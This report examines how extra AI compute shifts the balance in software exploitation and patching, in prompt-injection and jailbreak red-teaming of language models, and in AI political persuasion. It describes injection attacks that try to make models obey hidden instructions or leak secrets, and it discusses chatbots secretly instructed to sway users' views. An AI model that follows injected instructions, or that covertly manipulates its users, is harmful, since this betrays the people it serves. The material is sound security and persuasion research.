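Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, compared finding, exploiting and patching directly. They used 40 flaws in 25 real software systems, for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. With up to three attempts, the best of eight agents managed the following:

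| Task | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| Find a flaw without being told about it, and exploit it | 12.5% |
| Exploit a described flaw | 67.5% |
| Patch a described flaw | 90% |

Many patches can be very short. In one system for managing AI applications, any user could delete another organisation's project because the code never checked who owned it. An agent fixed this by adding one condition to a database query. Writing the exploit took more steps, including logging in as one user and deleting another organisation's project.

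The 90% success rate for patching does not show that defenders have an advantage. A patch counted as a success if it stopped the supplied exploit and the tests still passed, but bad patches passed this kind of check in DARPA's competition. Defenders also can't patch a flaw until someone finds it, and finding flaws was by far the hardest task for these agents.

The results also depended on the software around the model. Three commercial coding agents patched 87.5% to 90% of the flaws and exploited 32.5% to 57.5%. The researchers' own agents, which worked through plain commands, were about as good at patching as at exploiting. All the models date from early 2025, and the Mythos results show how much better models have become at finding flaws since then, so the gap between finding and patching may now be much smaller.

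### Five days to exploit, 55 days to patch

A patch protects only those who install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the code, work out what the patch fixed, and use the flaw against anyone who hasn't updated.

The best-known measurements of how quickly attackers exploit flaws and defenders fix them predate the recent surge in AI-assisted attacks. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that the average time to exploit a flaw had fallen from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after patches were released to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using.

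In a simple model where half of the remaining vulnerable machines get the patch every 55 days, 94% are still vulnerable after five days (0.5^(5/55)). To patch 90% by the fifth day, half of the remaining machines would have to get the patch every day and a half. KBY Technologies reports that, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised patching within hours.

AI may now be further shortening the time attackers need. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source maintainer whose own agents could find an exploit "*just by knowing roughly what it was about*", before the public patch was available. Open-source projects often keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix, but this fails if a rumour is enough to reveal the flaw.

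Other results are consistent with this one maintainer's experience. AgentXploit's exploiting agent usually succeeded once it had a description of the flaw. In DARPA's competition, the AI systems found 22 planted flaws that standard automated testing had missed, and 15 of these were in challenges that showed which code had recently changed. Those changes introduced flaws, whereas a patch fixes one, but both narrow the search in much the same way.

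A reader's comment under Schneier's post cites a newer average of minus seven days from Mandiant's *M-Trends* report, meaning exploitation begins, on average, a week before the patch comes out. If that is right, installing patches faster cannot by itself protect against many of these attacks. It would still help against criminals who later use the same flaws on anyone still exposed.

The surge in newly discovered flaws has also brought record numbers of patches. The work of installing them grows more slowly than the number of flaws, because one update can contain hundreds of fixes. But organisations were already behind on installing patches. Martin reports that the NCSC found even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws "for which patches are available", because the victims had not installed them in time. Some organisations also run systems so old that their makers no longer issue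 patches.

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a trial in which teams from nine British government organisations spent a month using AI models to search their public code for weaknesses. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. The organisations have fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them. But the agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them, and each fix still had to go through the department's normal process. Spending another £13,000 on tokens would have added to the backlog, unless the tokens had been used to filter the findings.

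Defenders can use compute to shorten some of these steps, such as by testing an update on a copy of the system or working out which machines need it first. They still need someone to approve the change and a time when the system can be offline. Attackers need neither, so extra compute probably speeds up exploiting the flaw more than installing the update.

### Who answers for the agent's mistakes?

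Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued more broadly in September 2026 that defenders cannot use AI agents as freely as attackers can. His post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political.

Martin adds that an attacker's agent gets a clear signal, because an exploit either works or doesn't, while a defender's agent often has no such signal. Mistakes also have different consequences for the two sides. An attacker who fails may lose nothing more than the attempt, but a defender acts on the live system it is trying to protect. A bad patch can cut off remote access for the whole staff, and a badly chosen firewall rule can stop the business from working. Chismon writes that some company directors would see little difference between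 this and a successful attack. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it, which limits how quickly the defender can act and how much compute it can use.

The size of this limit depends on the action. Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability p that an attacker controls a machine. Disconnecting the machine prevents damage D if the agent is right and causes disruption C if it is wrong. Acting is worthwhile when pD is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

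p > C / (C + D)

If disconnecting an employee's laptop costs $500 and could prevent $50,000 of damage, the agent should disconnect it even if it is only 1% sure of an attack. If the machine runs the company's sales, and an outage would cost as much as the attack, the agent should wait until it is more than 50% sure. More compute helps only if it makes the agent's estimate of this probability more accurate, and the BOTS results are mixed on whether it does.

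Chismon gives similar advice in his post. He tells organisations to judge each use of an agent by how far its effects reach, how serious and predictable they are, how critical the system is, and whether someone can undo the action. He suggests starting with low-risk work, such as summarising reports about new threats.

His argument applies less to the other jobs in this section. An agent that investigates an alert only has to read logs, so it can run all night without breaking anything. Its main problem is that it has no signal of success. An agent that writes patches can work on a copy of the code and has at least a partial way to check them. Live systems are at risk when someone installs the patch or lets the agent respond to an intruder.

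The best reply comes from the NCSC itself, which, in Martin's account of its November annual report, expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they own or run the systems and can monitor them, alter them and decide what counts as normal use. This control lets defenders build some of the feedback that Chismon finds missing. They can rehearse a change on a replica, record more of what happens on their machines, and plant fake passwords that no honest user would try. They can also redesign the network so that a wrong decision affects only a small part of it. An outside attacker starts with none of this control and has to discover how the network works while trying to stay hidden.

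The experiments with defending agents on simulated networks support both positions. Agents with control of the machines often stopped the attack, but one locked itself out, the sort of accident Chismon has in mind. A hospital or bank could not undo such an accident by restarting a simulation, as the researchers could.

The two NCSC positions are compatible, because Chismon describes what defenders can safely do now and the annual report describes an advantage they could gain only by investing. The British government has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents that will begin by detecting and blocking attacks. Chismon says that making such autonomous actions safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem, and the NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on it as part of the project.

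## Red-teaming AI models, and longer reasoning as a defence

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as emails, web pages or security logs. An email might tell the agent to forward private messages, for example. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its own rules, for instance by helping with a crime. Red teams try both kinds of attack, and a model's robustness is the share of attacks it resists.

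A defender can use inference compute during an attack by having the target model reason for longer before it answers. A model that answers immediately may follow whichever instruction is worded most forcefully. With longer reasoning, it can check its own answer by working out who wrote each instruction, which rule applies and whether the request conflicts with that rule. This defence does not require advance knowledge of the attack, unlike adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples of attacks.

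### OpenAI's test of both sides' resources

The first result came from OpenAI in January 2025. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and varied both sides' resources. They gave the defender more compute by requesting more reasoning, without training it against the attacks. Depending on the test, they gave the attacker longer hostile text, more tries (up to 25) or more steps of automatic optimisation.

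Many of the tasks had a clear right answer. In one set, the model had to solve a mathematics problem while ignoring a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker won if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as 42. In one transcript, the model considered answering 42, noted that the instruction to do so came from the block it had to ignore, and multiplied 66 by 53 to get 3,498. In another task, the model had to answer a question using a web page in which the attacker had planted instructions.

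On the mathematics problems, stronger attacks succeeded more often, but for any fixed level of attacker resources, the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. On the web-page task, the success rate reached zero in most settings.

The main exception was harmful requests where the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker got a forbidden answer within a few tries, however much the model reasoned. General information about how people plagiarise, for example, can help a teacher as well as a cheat. Human graders often disagree about whether such an answer breaks the rules, so some of these successes may not have been violations. Zaremba and colleagues compare the rules to a law and the model to a judge, because more time helps a judge apply a clear law but doesn't fill gaps in it.

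They also had 40 human red-teamers attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The red-teamers found 20 successful attacks at each level, and the researchers then tried each attack at the other four levels:

| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
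| Attacks from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest reasoning level roughly doubled the work of finding an attack. The averages are rough because each level had only 20 successes, and levels 2 to 4 can't be told apart. Attacks found elsewhere worked about half as often at level 3 as at level 1, but reasoning beyond level 3 hardly reduced their success rate further.

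More reasoning helped on average, but not always. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in a typical case, apparently because it got stuck in unproductive loops. Attackers could also sometimes make o1-mini reason less, although a monitor can spot an unusually short chain of reasoning.

*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reports similarly mixed results for nine newer reasoning models put under pressure over several turns of conversation. Most did much better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. A defence based on the model's confidence failed because long reasoning had made the models overconfident.

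### When the attacker can read the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. They controlled the length of reasoning directly, by cutting it off at a set number of tokens or prompting the model to continue if it stopped early. Raising the limit from 100 tokens to 16,000 had these effects on the final answers:

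| Attack | Model | Attacks resisted at 100 tokens | At 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B | about 35% | about 75% |
| Extracting a secret from the model's instructions | QwQ-32B | about 60% | about 80% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | about 70% | about 70% |

The flat third row agrees with OpenAI's finding on ambiguous rules. In the first row, the odds of resisting an injection rose from about 0.54 to 3 as the token limit rose 160-fold. On the Elo scale, that is a robustness gain of about 135 points for each tenfold increase in the limit. KataGo gained about the same from deeper search against the ring attack, and much more in ordinary play.

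Even 135 points may overstate the benefit of longer reasoning. Forcing a reasoning model to answer after 100 tokens handicaps it unnaturally, and Wu and colleagues used simple attacks that they had not adapted to the defence. The gain looks smaller on a newer model. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that raising GPT-5.6 Terra's reasoning effort from low to high cut one automated attacker's success rate within ten attempts only from 48.4% to 43.6%.

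All these figures apply only when the attacker sees just the final answer. Some developers also show users the reasoning, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it. Wu and colleagues checked whether the forbidden material appeared anywhere in the reasoning, even if the final answer was safe. By this measure, more reasoning made the models less robust. For one 14-billion-parameter model, resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. Resistance to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% across the models.

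The repeated-attempts formula explains this, with each token counting as one attempt. If every token has a 0.01% chance of revealing something forbidden, the chance of at least one leak is 1% in 100 tokens and 80% in 16,000.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret key is lost as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, and dangerous instructions are as useful to an attacker there as in the answer. A prompt injection usually aims to make the agent do something, so compromised reasoning may be harmless if the agent doesn't act on it. Wu and colleagues note this, and it means their most dramatic figure is the least worrying in practice.

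Hiding the reasoning solves only part of the problem, because some agents use tools while they reason and can take a harmful action before answering. In a simulation of this, one model's resistance fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 tokens to 8,000. Hidden reasoning can also leak. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

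### What training has to supply first

Reasoning helps less when the model misperceives its input. OpenAI also tested a version of o1 on images that attackers had subtly altered to make models misidentify them. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) points out that extra reasoning cut the success rate of these attacks only from 46% to 39%.

They propose that inference compute adds more robustness when the model's training data contained components similar to those of the attacked input. A model that was never trained on altered pictures may misread them so badly that it can't apply its rules, however long it reasons. If they are right, adversarial training would make later use of inference compute more effective.

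To test this, McDonald and colleagues compared three related vision models with different amounts of adversarial training. The attacker had full access to each model and altered a picture step by step until the model gave the wrong answer. The defender used more compute by repeating a protective instruction, a crude stand-in for longer reasoning. The table shows the average number of steps the attacker needed:

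| Adversarial training | No protective instruction | Instruction given once | Instruction given five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The heavily trained model gained far more than the others, as the hypothesis predicts. But most of its gain came from giving the instruction once, and repeating it four times added only about 12 steps. Light training helped more against a weaker attacker. When the attacker could change each picture only a quarter as much, giving the instruction five times raised the lightly trained model's average from 18.8 steps to 27.2. The heavily trained model then withstood all 100 steps.

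In another experiment, the models reasoned in writing before identifying 200 altered pictures. Accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points for the model with no adversarial training, 9.5 for the one with light training and 11 for the one with heavy training. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant. With only 200 pictures, the differences between the three gains could easily be due to chance, so this experiment is weaker support than the first. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained 0.5 and 5 points.

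They also tested a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model that used thousands of reasoning tokens per image. The model became significantly more robust only after they adversarially trained the part that processes images.

These results are evidence against the premise that compute is the scarce input, because a defender whose model lacks the right training gains little from longer reasoning. Most of the models were small, however. Adversarial training can also make a model worse at ordinary work, so McDonald and colleagues recommend it mainly for models with security uses.

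### Recent Claude models, with and without reasoning

Tests of current models show a less regular pattern. Anthropic publishes the results of prompt-injection tests in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Some of these tests use an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, which trains it on the same scenarios that it later attacks. In coding tests, the attacker gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The figures below, from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's September card for Sonnet 5, give the share of attempts that succeeded with extra safeguards off:

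| Model and task | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, coding, weaker attacker | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Sonnet 5, coding, stronger attacker | 19.5% | 40.3% |
| Sonnet 5, operating a computer | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.0% | 17.4% |
| Opus 4.8, operating a computer | 7.1% | 6.2% |
| Opus 4.8, web browsing | 31.5% | 17.8% |

The first row amounts to about 24 successes against 12 in 8,000 attempts, concentrated in a few scenarios, so it is weak evidence either way. Reasoning more than halved the success rate in the other two coding comparisons. In web browsing, it made Opus 4.8 considerably easier to attack, and the card gives no reason. Wu and colleagues' tool experiment suggests a possible explanation: a longer chain of reasoning may give an injected instruction more chances to trigger an action.

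Sonnet 5 provides the cleanest comparison in coding, because a safety filter passed many requests meant for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8, so their coding scores partly reflect that model. The September figures also correct an error from July, when Sonnet 5 seemed equally robust in coding with and without reasoning. Gray Swan later found that a changed default had left reasoning on in both sets of runs.

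Improving the attacker had a much larger effect than reasoning. Gray Swan trained its stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Sonnet 5 with reasoning, the stronger attacker's success rate was about 65 times the weaker one's. Reasoning raised the stronger attacker's average number of attempts per success from about 2.5 to 5, which makes little difference to an attacker with 200 attempts. The stronger attacker got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios when Sonnet 5 used reasoning, and in all 40 when it didn't.

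Anthropic calls this test "highly permissive". Real attackers usually can't train on the exact system they will face, and each failed attempt may alert someone. Still, the result resembles the Go experiments, where an adversary trained to find one program's weaknesses kept winning even when that program searched much more deeply.

The defender can also use compute to run a separate filter over incoming material. For Opus 5, adding such a filter cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 91% to 18%. Turning on reasoning did not help, since the rate without the filter was 85% with reasoning off and 91% with it on. The filter helped Sonnet 5 less, cutting the success rate from 19.5% to 15.8% with reasoning on.

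With both this filter and a second one that blocks dangerous actions, no attack succeeded in 110 browsing scenarios against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. But the attacks had been developed against an older model. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attackers who adapted to 12 published defences beat them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had reported almost no successful attacks.

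### How far repeated attempts get

Attackers also gain from repeated automated attempts. The figures below come from several different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. The last column shows what the repeated-attempts formula would give:

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
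| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

The Opus 4.5 figures are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures are from VentureBeat, and the rest are from Anthropic's cards. In the first three rows, actual success is well below the figure in the last column because the scenarios vary in difficulty.

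The task can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. The low rates in the last two rows come from a fixed set of attacks, and the stronger Gray Swan attacker did far better against both models.

### Reasoning on every request

A defender that relies on longer reasoning has to pay for it on every request, because it doesn't know which ones are attacks. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from deeplearning.ai, lists Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens. If the provider charges for reasoning as output, 2,000 extra tokens per request would cost ten cents, or $100,000 a day for a service that handles a million requests daily.

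Let q be the share of requests that are attacks, r the reduction in the attacker's chance of success, D the damage from a successful attack and c the cost of the extra reasoning per request. The reasoning pays for itself when

q × r × D > c

Suppose a successful attack does $1,000 of damage and reasoning cuts the chance of success by 21 percentage points, as it did for Sonnet 5 against the stronger attacker. At ten cents a request, the extra reasoning is worth paying for if more than about one request in 2,100 is an attack. The net cost of the defence is lower if the extra reasoning also improves ordinary answers, as Zaremba and colleagues say it generally does.

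The defender can save money by reserving longer reasoning for when the stakes are high, such as before the agent sends money or deletes files. If 1% of requests got longer reasoning, the daily bill would fall to $1,000, but the defender would have to recognise the dangerous requests in advance.

An attacker can spread the cost of finding one attack over many targets. Anthropic notes that someone can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it. If finding a working email costs $1,000, that is $1 per inbox, and each further inbox costs almost nothing. The defender, however, pays for extra reasoning on every email, harmless or not.

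Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks require impractical amounts of compute rather than make them impossible, and that red teams should measure the attacker's compute rather than count attempts. On one eight-billion-parameter model, the least efficient of three attack methods needed about 20 times as much compute as the most efficient to succeed on half of the test requests. A defence that stopped only the least efficient method would therefore hardly increase the compute an attacker needs.

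The method that used the least compute needed about 26 trillion arithmetic operations per request, including those for running the target model and judging its answers. A modern data-centre processor can do that in under a second at its rated speed. Doubling that amount of compute would deter almost nobody, and an attacker's main obstacle would be the risk of being noticed or blocked.

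## Influence operations

An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what people believe or do, usually while hiding who is behind it. A government might run news sites that pose as independent, or a company might secretly instruct its chatbot to favour one policy. The total effect is roughly the product of two factors:

people reached × average change per person reached

With more inference compute, a model might argue better, and an operator could run more copies of it to reach more people. But the operator can count views and replies without finding out whether anyone changed their mind, whereas a hacker usually learns at once whether an exploit worked.

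### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest set of experiments on the second factor comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They recruited 76,977 adults in the UK, who rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then talked with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues. On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers varied several things separately:

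| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Picking the best of several replies, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Picking the best of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 |

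The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour after its main training. The difference was larger than the 3.2-point gain they predict from a hundredfold increase in training compute. Personalisation, a common worry about AI propaganda, added very little.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) later tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and also found large effects. On an immigration policy, talking with a model raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. Contrary to the earlier advice, telling the models to use facts gave no overall advantage, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

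### The best of twelve replies

The last two rows of the table come from a method that uses extra inference compute directly. At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, or 20 in a later experiment. A second model predicted how much each reply would change the person's opinion, and the person saw only the reply with the highest score. This second model was an imperfect checker, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations.

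With this method, a small open-weight model went from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' candidate replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

A simple model shows why, and what a larger budget might add. Suppose the persuasiveness of candidate replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the checker's scores have correlation ρ with the true effects. The expected gain from picking the top-scoring reply out of k is

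ρ × σ × m(k)

where m(k) is the expected highest value among k draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.63 for 12 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. If 12 candidates add 2.3 points, 100 would add about 3.5 and 1,000 about 4.6. Doubling the gain would therefore take more than 80 times as many candidates, even if the checker stayed equally reliable on extreme replies. The experiments did not test a range of values of k on the same models, so there is no measured curve to compare with this one.

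Improving the checker is also expensive, because it requires measuring human reactions. Suppose opinions after a conversation have a standard deviation of 20 points, after adjusting for what people thought before. An operator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two versions of a chatbot then needs about 6,300 people per version, and generating more tokens does not reduce that number.

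The search also lowered the open-weight models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Instructions to use facts had a larger effect on the newer GPT-4o, cutting its share from 78% to 62%, apparently because it made so many more claims. Yet falsehood itself didn't seem to help, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to invent information.

### More words or more thought?

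Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies a model's inference budget and measures how far people change their minds. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) found that o3, a reasoning model, did no worse than human persuaders in a role-play, but it did not compare o3 with a model on a smaller inference budget.

The closest test on people limited how much the model could write. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested several models against human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though they chose the issues, prepared for weeks and could win £1,000. This result is stronger than that of *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which found too little evidence of any overall difference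 between models and people.

The researchers then slowed the AI to the debaters' pace, so that it wrote about 55 words after a minute and a half instead of 294 in under a second. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Volume therefore seems to explain much of the AI's advantage, although the test changed length and speed together. This use of compute has a limit, because six or seven replies of 294 words already give the other person nearly 2,000 words to read.

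Hidden reasoning has no such limit, but the evidence for it is weak and comes from models persuading other models. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, turned reasoning on in three persuader models without showing the reasoning to the target. On questions with a known answer, the rate of successful persuasion changed by −8.7, −2.4 and +1.7 percentage points. Showing the reasoning helped a great deal, but meaningless text of the same length helped almost as much:

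| What the target model saw | Successful persuasion |
|---|---|
| The argument alone | 46.3% |
| The argument and random tokens | 61.6% |
| The argument and the real reasoning | 65.8% |
| The argument and its conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |

People would presumably notice a page of random tokens, so these figures are weak evidence about human audiences. Reasoning helped the targets more consistently. When they reasoned before answering, persuasion fell by 3.4 points if the persuader's reasoning was hidden and by 10.4 if it was visible.

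### Opinions, signatures and ten months later

Operators sometimes want people to act, not just change their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a conversation with a model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Telling the model to use facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures.

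A checker trained to predict changes of opinion might therefore pick the wrong replies for an operation that wants donations or votes. The gains in signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause, so an operator might do better by finding supporters than by arguing with opponents.

The effects on opinion also fade. A follow-up with the debate study's participants five to ten months later found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and that the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An operation meant to affect an election would have to reach people shortly before they vote, or reach them repeatedly.

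### Five cents to talk, $3.63 to find a listener

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured the cost of getting someone to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 on social media advertisements and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Inference added about five cents per conversation. If each conversation raises the chance of support by five percentage points, a persuaded voter costs about $74, of which inference accounts for $1.

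At these prices, an operator could use ten times as much inference compute and pay only 12% more per conversation. This would be worthwhile if it raised the effect from 5 points to more than about 5.6. Operators therefore have good reason to try using more inference to produce better arguments, since cutting back on it would free almost no money for reaching more people.

Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading a voter with ordinary video advertisements costs $100, which makes the chatbot look cheaper. But the comparison strongly favours the chatbot, because they assumed that advertisements work only 1% as well in real life as in a survey, while the chatbot works just as well in both. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

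Reaching more people was also hard. In a second campaign, which offered people $1 to talk, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

A company that already runs a popular chatbot does not have to pay for an audience. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much such a company could change its users' political views in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly told it to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.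 Other users had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

| Treatment | Average shift on a five-point scale | Shift in a hypothetical yes-or-no vote |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.05 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.49 | 21 percentage points |

The estimate of one percentage point is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

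Both factors in the formula help explain the tenfold difference. The secret instruction raised the share of users who received an argument by only 51 percentage points, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The users it reached moved by an estimated 0.09 points, about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. A brief remark during a chat about household bills is evidently much less persuasive than a proper argument. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded.

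Arguing more forcefully would have made the bias easier to notice. Even this restrained version made users slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company willing to train its model for persuasion might achieve more. But Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election, because they chose an issue on which few people have firm views.

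Users rarely raised such subjects with the chatbot. Velez and colleagues found that about 0.7% of conversations on their platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections. They also cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

### More articles and more accounts

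In real operations, the evidence that AI increases output is stronger than the evidence that it increases influence. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DCWeekly.org, a propaganda site with ties to Russia, before and after it adopted AI in September 2023. The site had mostly copied articles from other outlets, but then began using AI to rewrite stories from a wider range of sources. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports that output doubled while the articles stayed as persuasive as before. This is good evidence that AI saved the propagandists work, but doubling the number of articles does not necessarily double the readership.

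Propagandists can also generate text without an AI laboratory's permission. According to the OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025), a Russian network called CopyCop uses open-weight Llama 3 models on its own computers to run more than 300 fake news sites. Those models were already old by then, which suggests that CopyCop did not need the best available model.

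Audiences can ignore AI propaganda as easily as any other kind. Axios' *AI-powered disinformation targets Ukraine* (2025) describes a Russian-linked bot campaign around a meeting between Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin. The analysis company PeakMetrics found signs of generative AI, but the campaign's messages were similar to those of campaigns without it and drew similarly little engagement.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of more capable operations run by swarms of AI agents. The agents in a swarm keep separate identities, share information, adapt to people's reactions and pursue a common goal with little human direction. An ordinary botnet posts from a script, and a person directs most sets of fake personas. A swarm could instead join many online communities, see which arguments get replies, and spread the successful ones among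 its agents.

In principle, an AI swarm would use compute to increase both reach and persuasion. It would still get poor feedback, because an argument can attract replies without changing anyone's mind. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that the components already exist, but that nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

### Whose time is scarce?

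Sceptics object that propagandists could easily write false stories before language models existed, and that most of those stories went unnoticed. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will still see little political news even if AI use becomes widespread, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale.

The best reply is that AI can now supply individual conversations, which used to require a person's time. A million conversations of 14 minutes each, the typical length in the contest with the debaters, would take about 117 people a year of full-time work. Inference for them costs $50,000, or five cents each. Conversations also persuade people more than written messages do, so this is a real change in what an operator can afford.

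But each conversation also takes 14 minutes of the other person's time, and more compute does not reduce that time. Finding a million people through the advertisements described above would cost $3.63 million, about 73 times as much as the inference. A swarm might find them for less by joining discussions already under way. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns and covert operations reportedly already use AI to hold two-way text conversations, but this does not show how many people reply or how long they keep talking.

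The objection is therefore strong for fake news sites and bots that post slogans, but weaker for agents that people choose to talk to. It would weaken further if people began to rely on chatbots for political advice.

### Finding the fakes and checking the facts

Platforms can look for accounts that post similar text, act at the same times or share technical details such as an internet address. A model can easily vary the text, so defenders have to rely more on the other signs. Identity checks make each new account harder to create, regardless of which model runs it. There is little public evidence on how often detectors miss coordinated AI accounts or wrongly flag real users, so it is hard to say which side gains more from extra compute.

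A biased public chatbot is easier to catch, because anyone can question it. Velez and colleagues suggest regular audits that send the same prompts and look for changes in the answers. Their chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. An auditor who held 100 similar conversations would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one mention (1 − 0.966^100). The auditor would still need to know how often an unbiased chatbot mentions the subject, and a company could evade the audit by influencing only selected users.

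Telling people they are talking to an AI does little to protect them from persuasion. When Chen and colleagues had a chatbot identify itself as either a human or an AI, it was equally persuasive either way.

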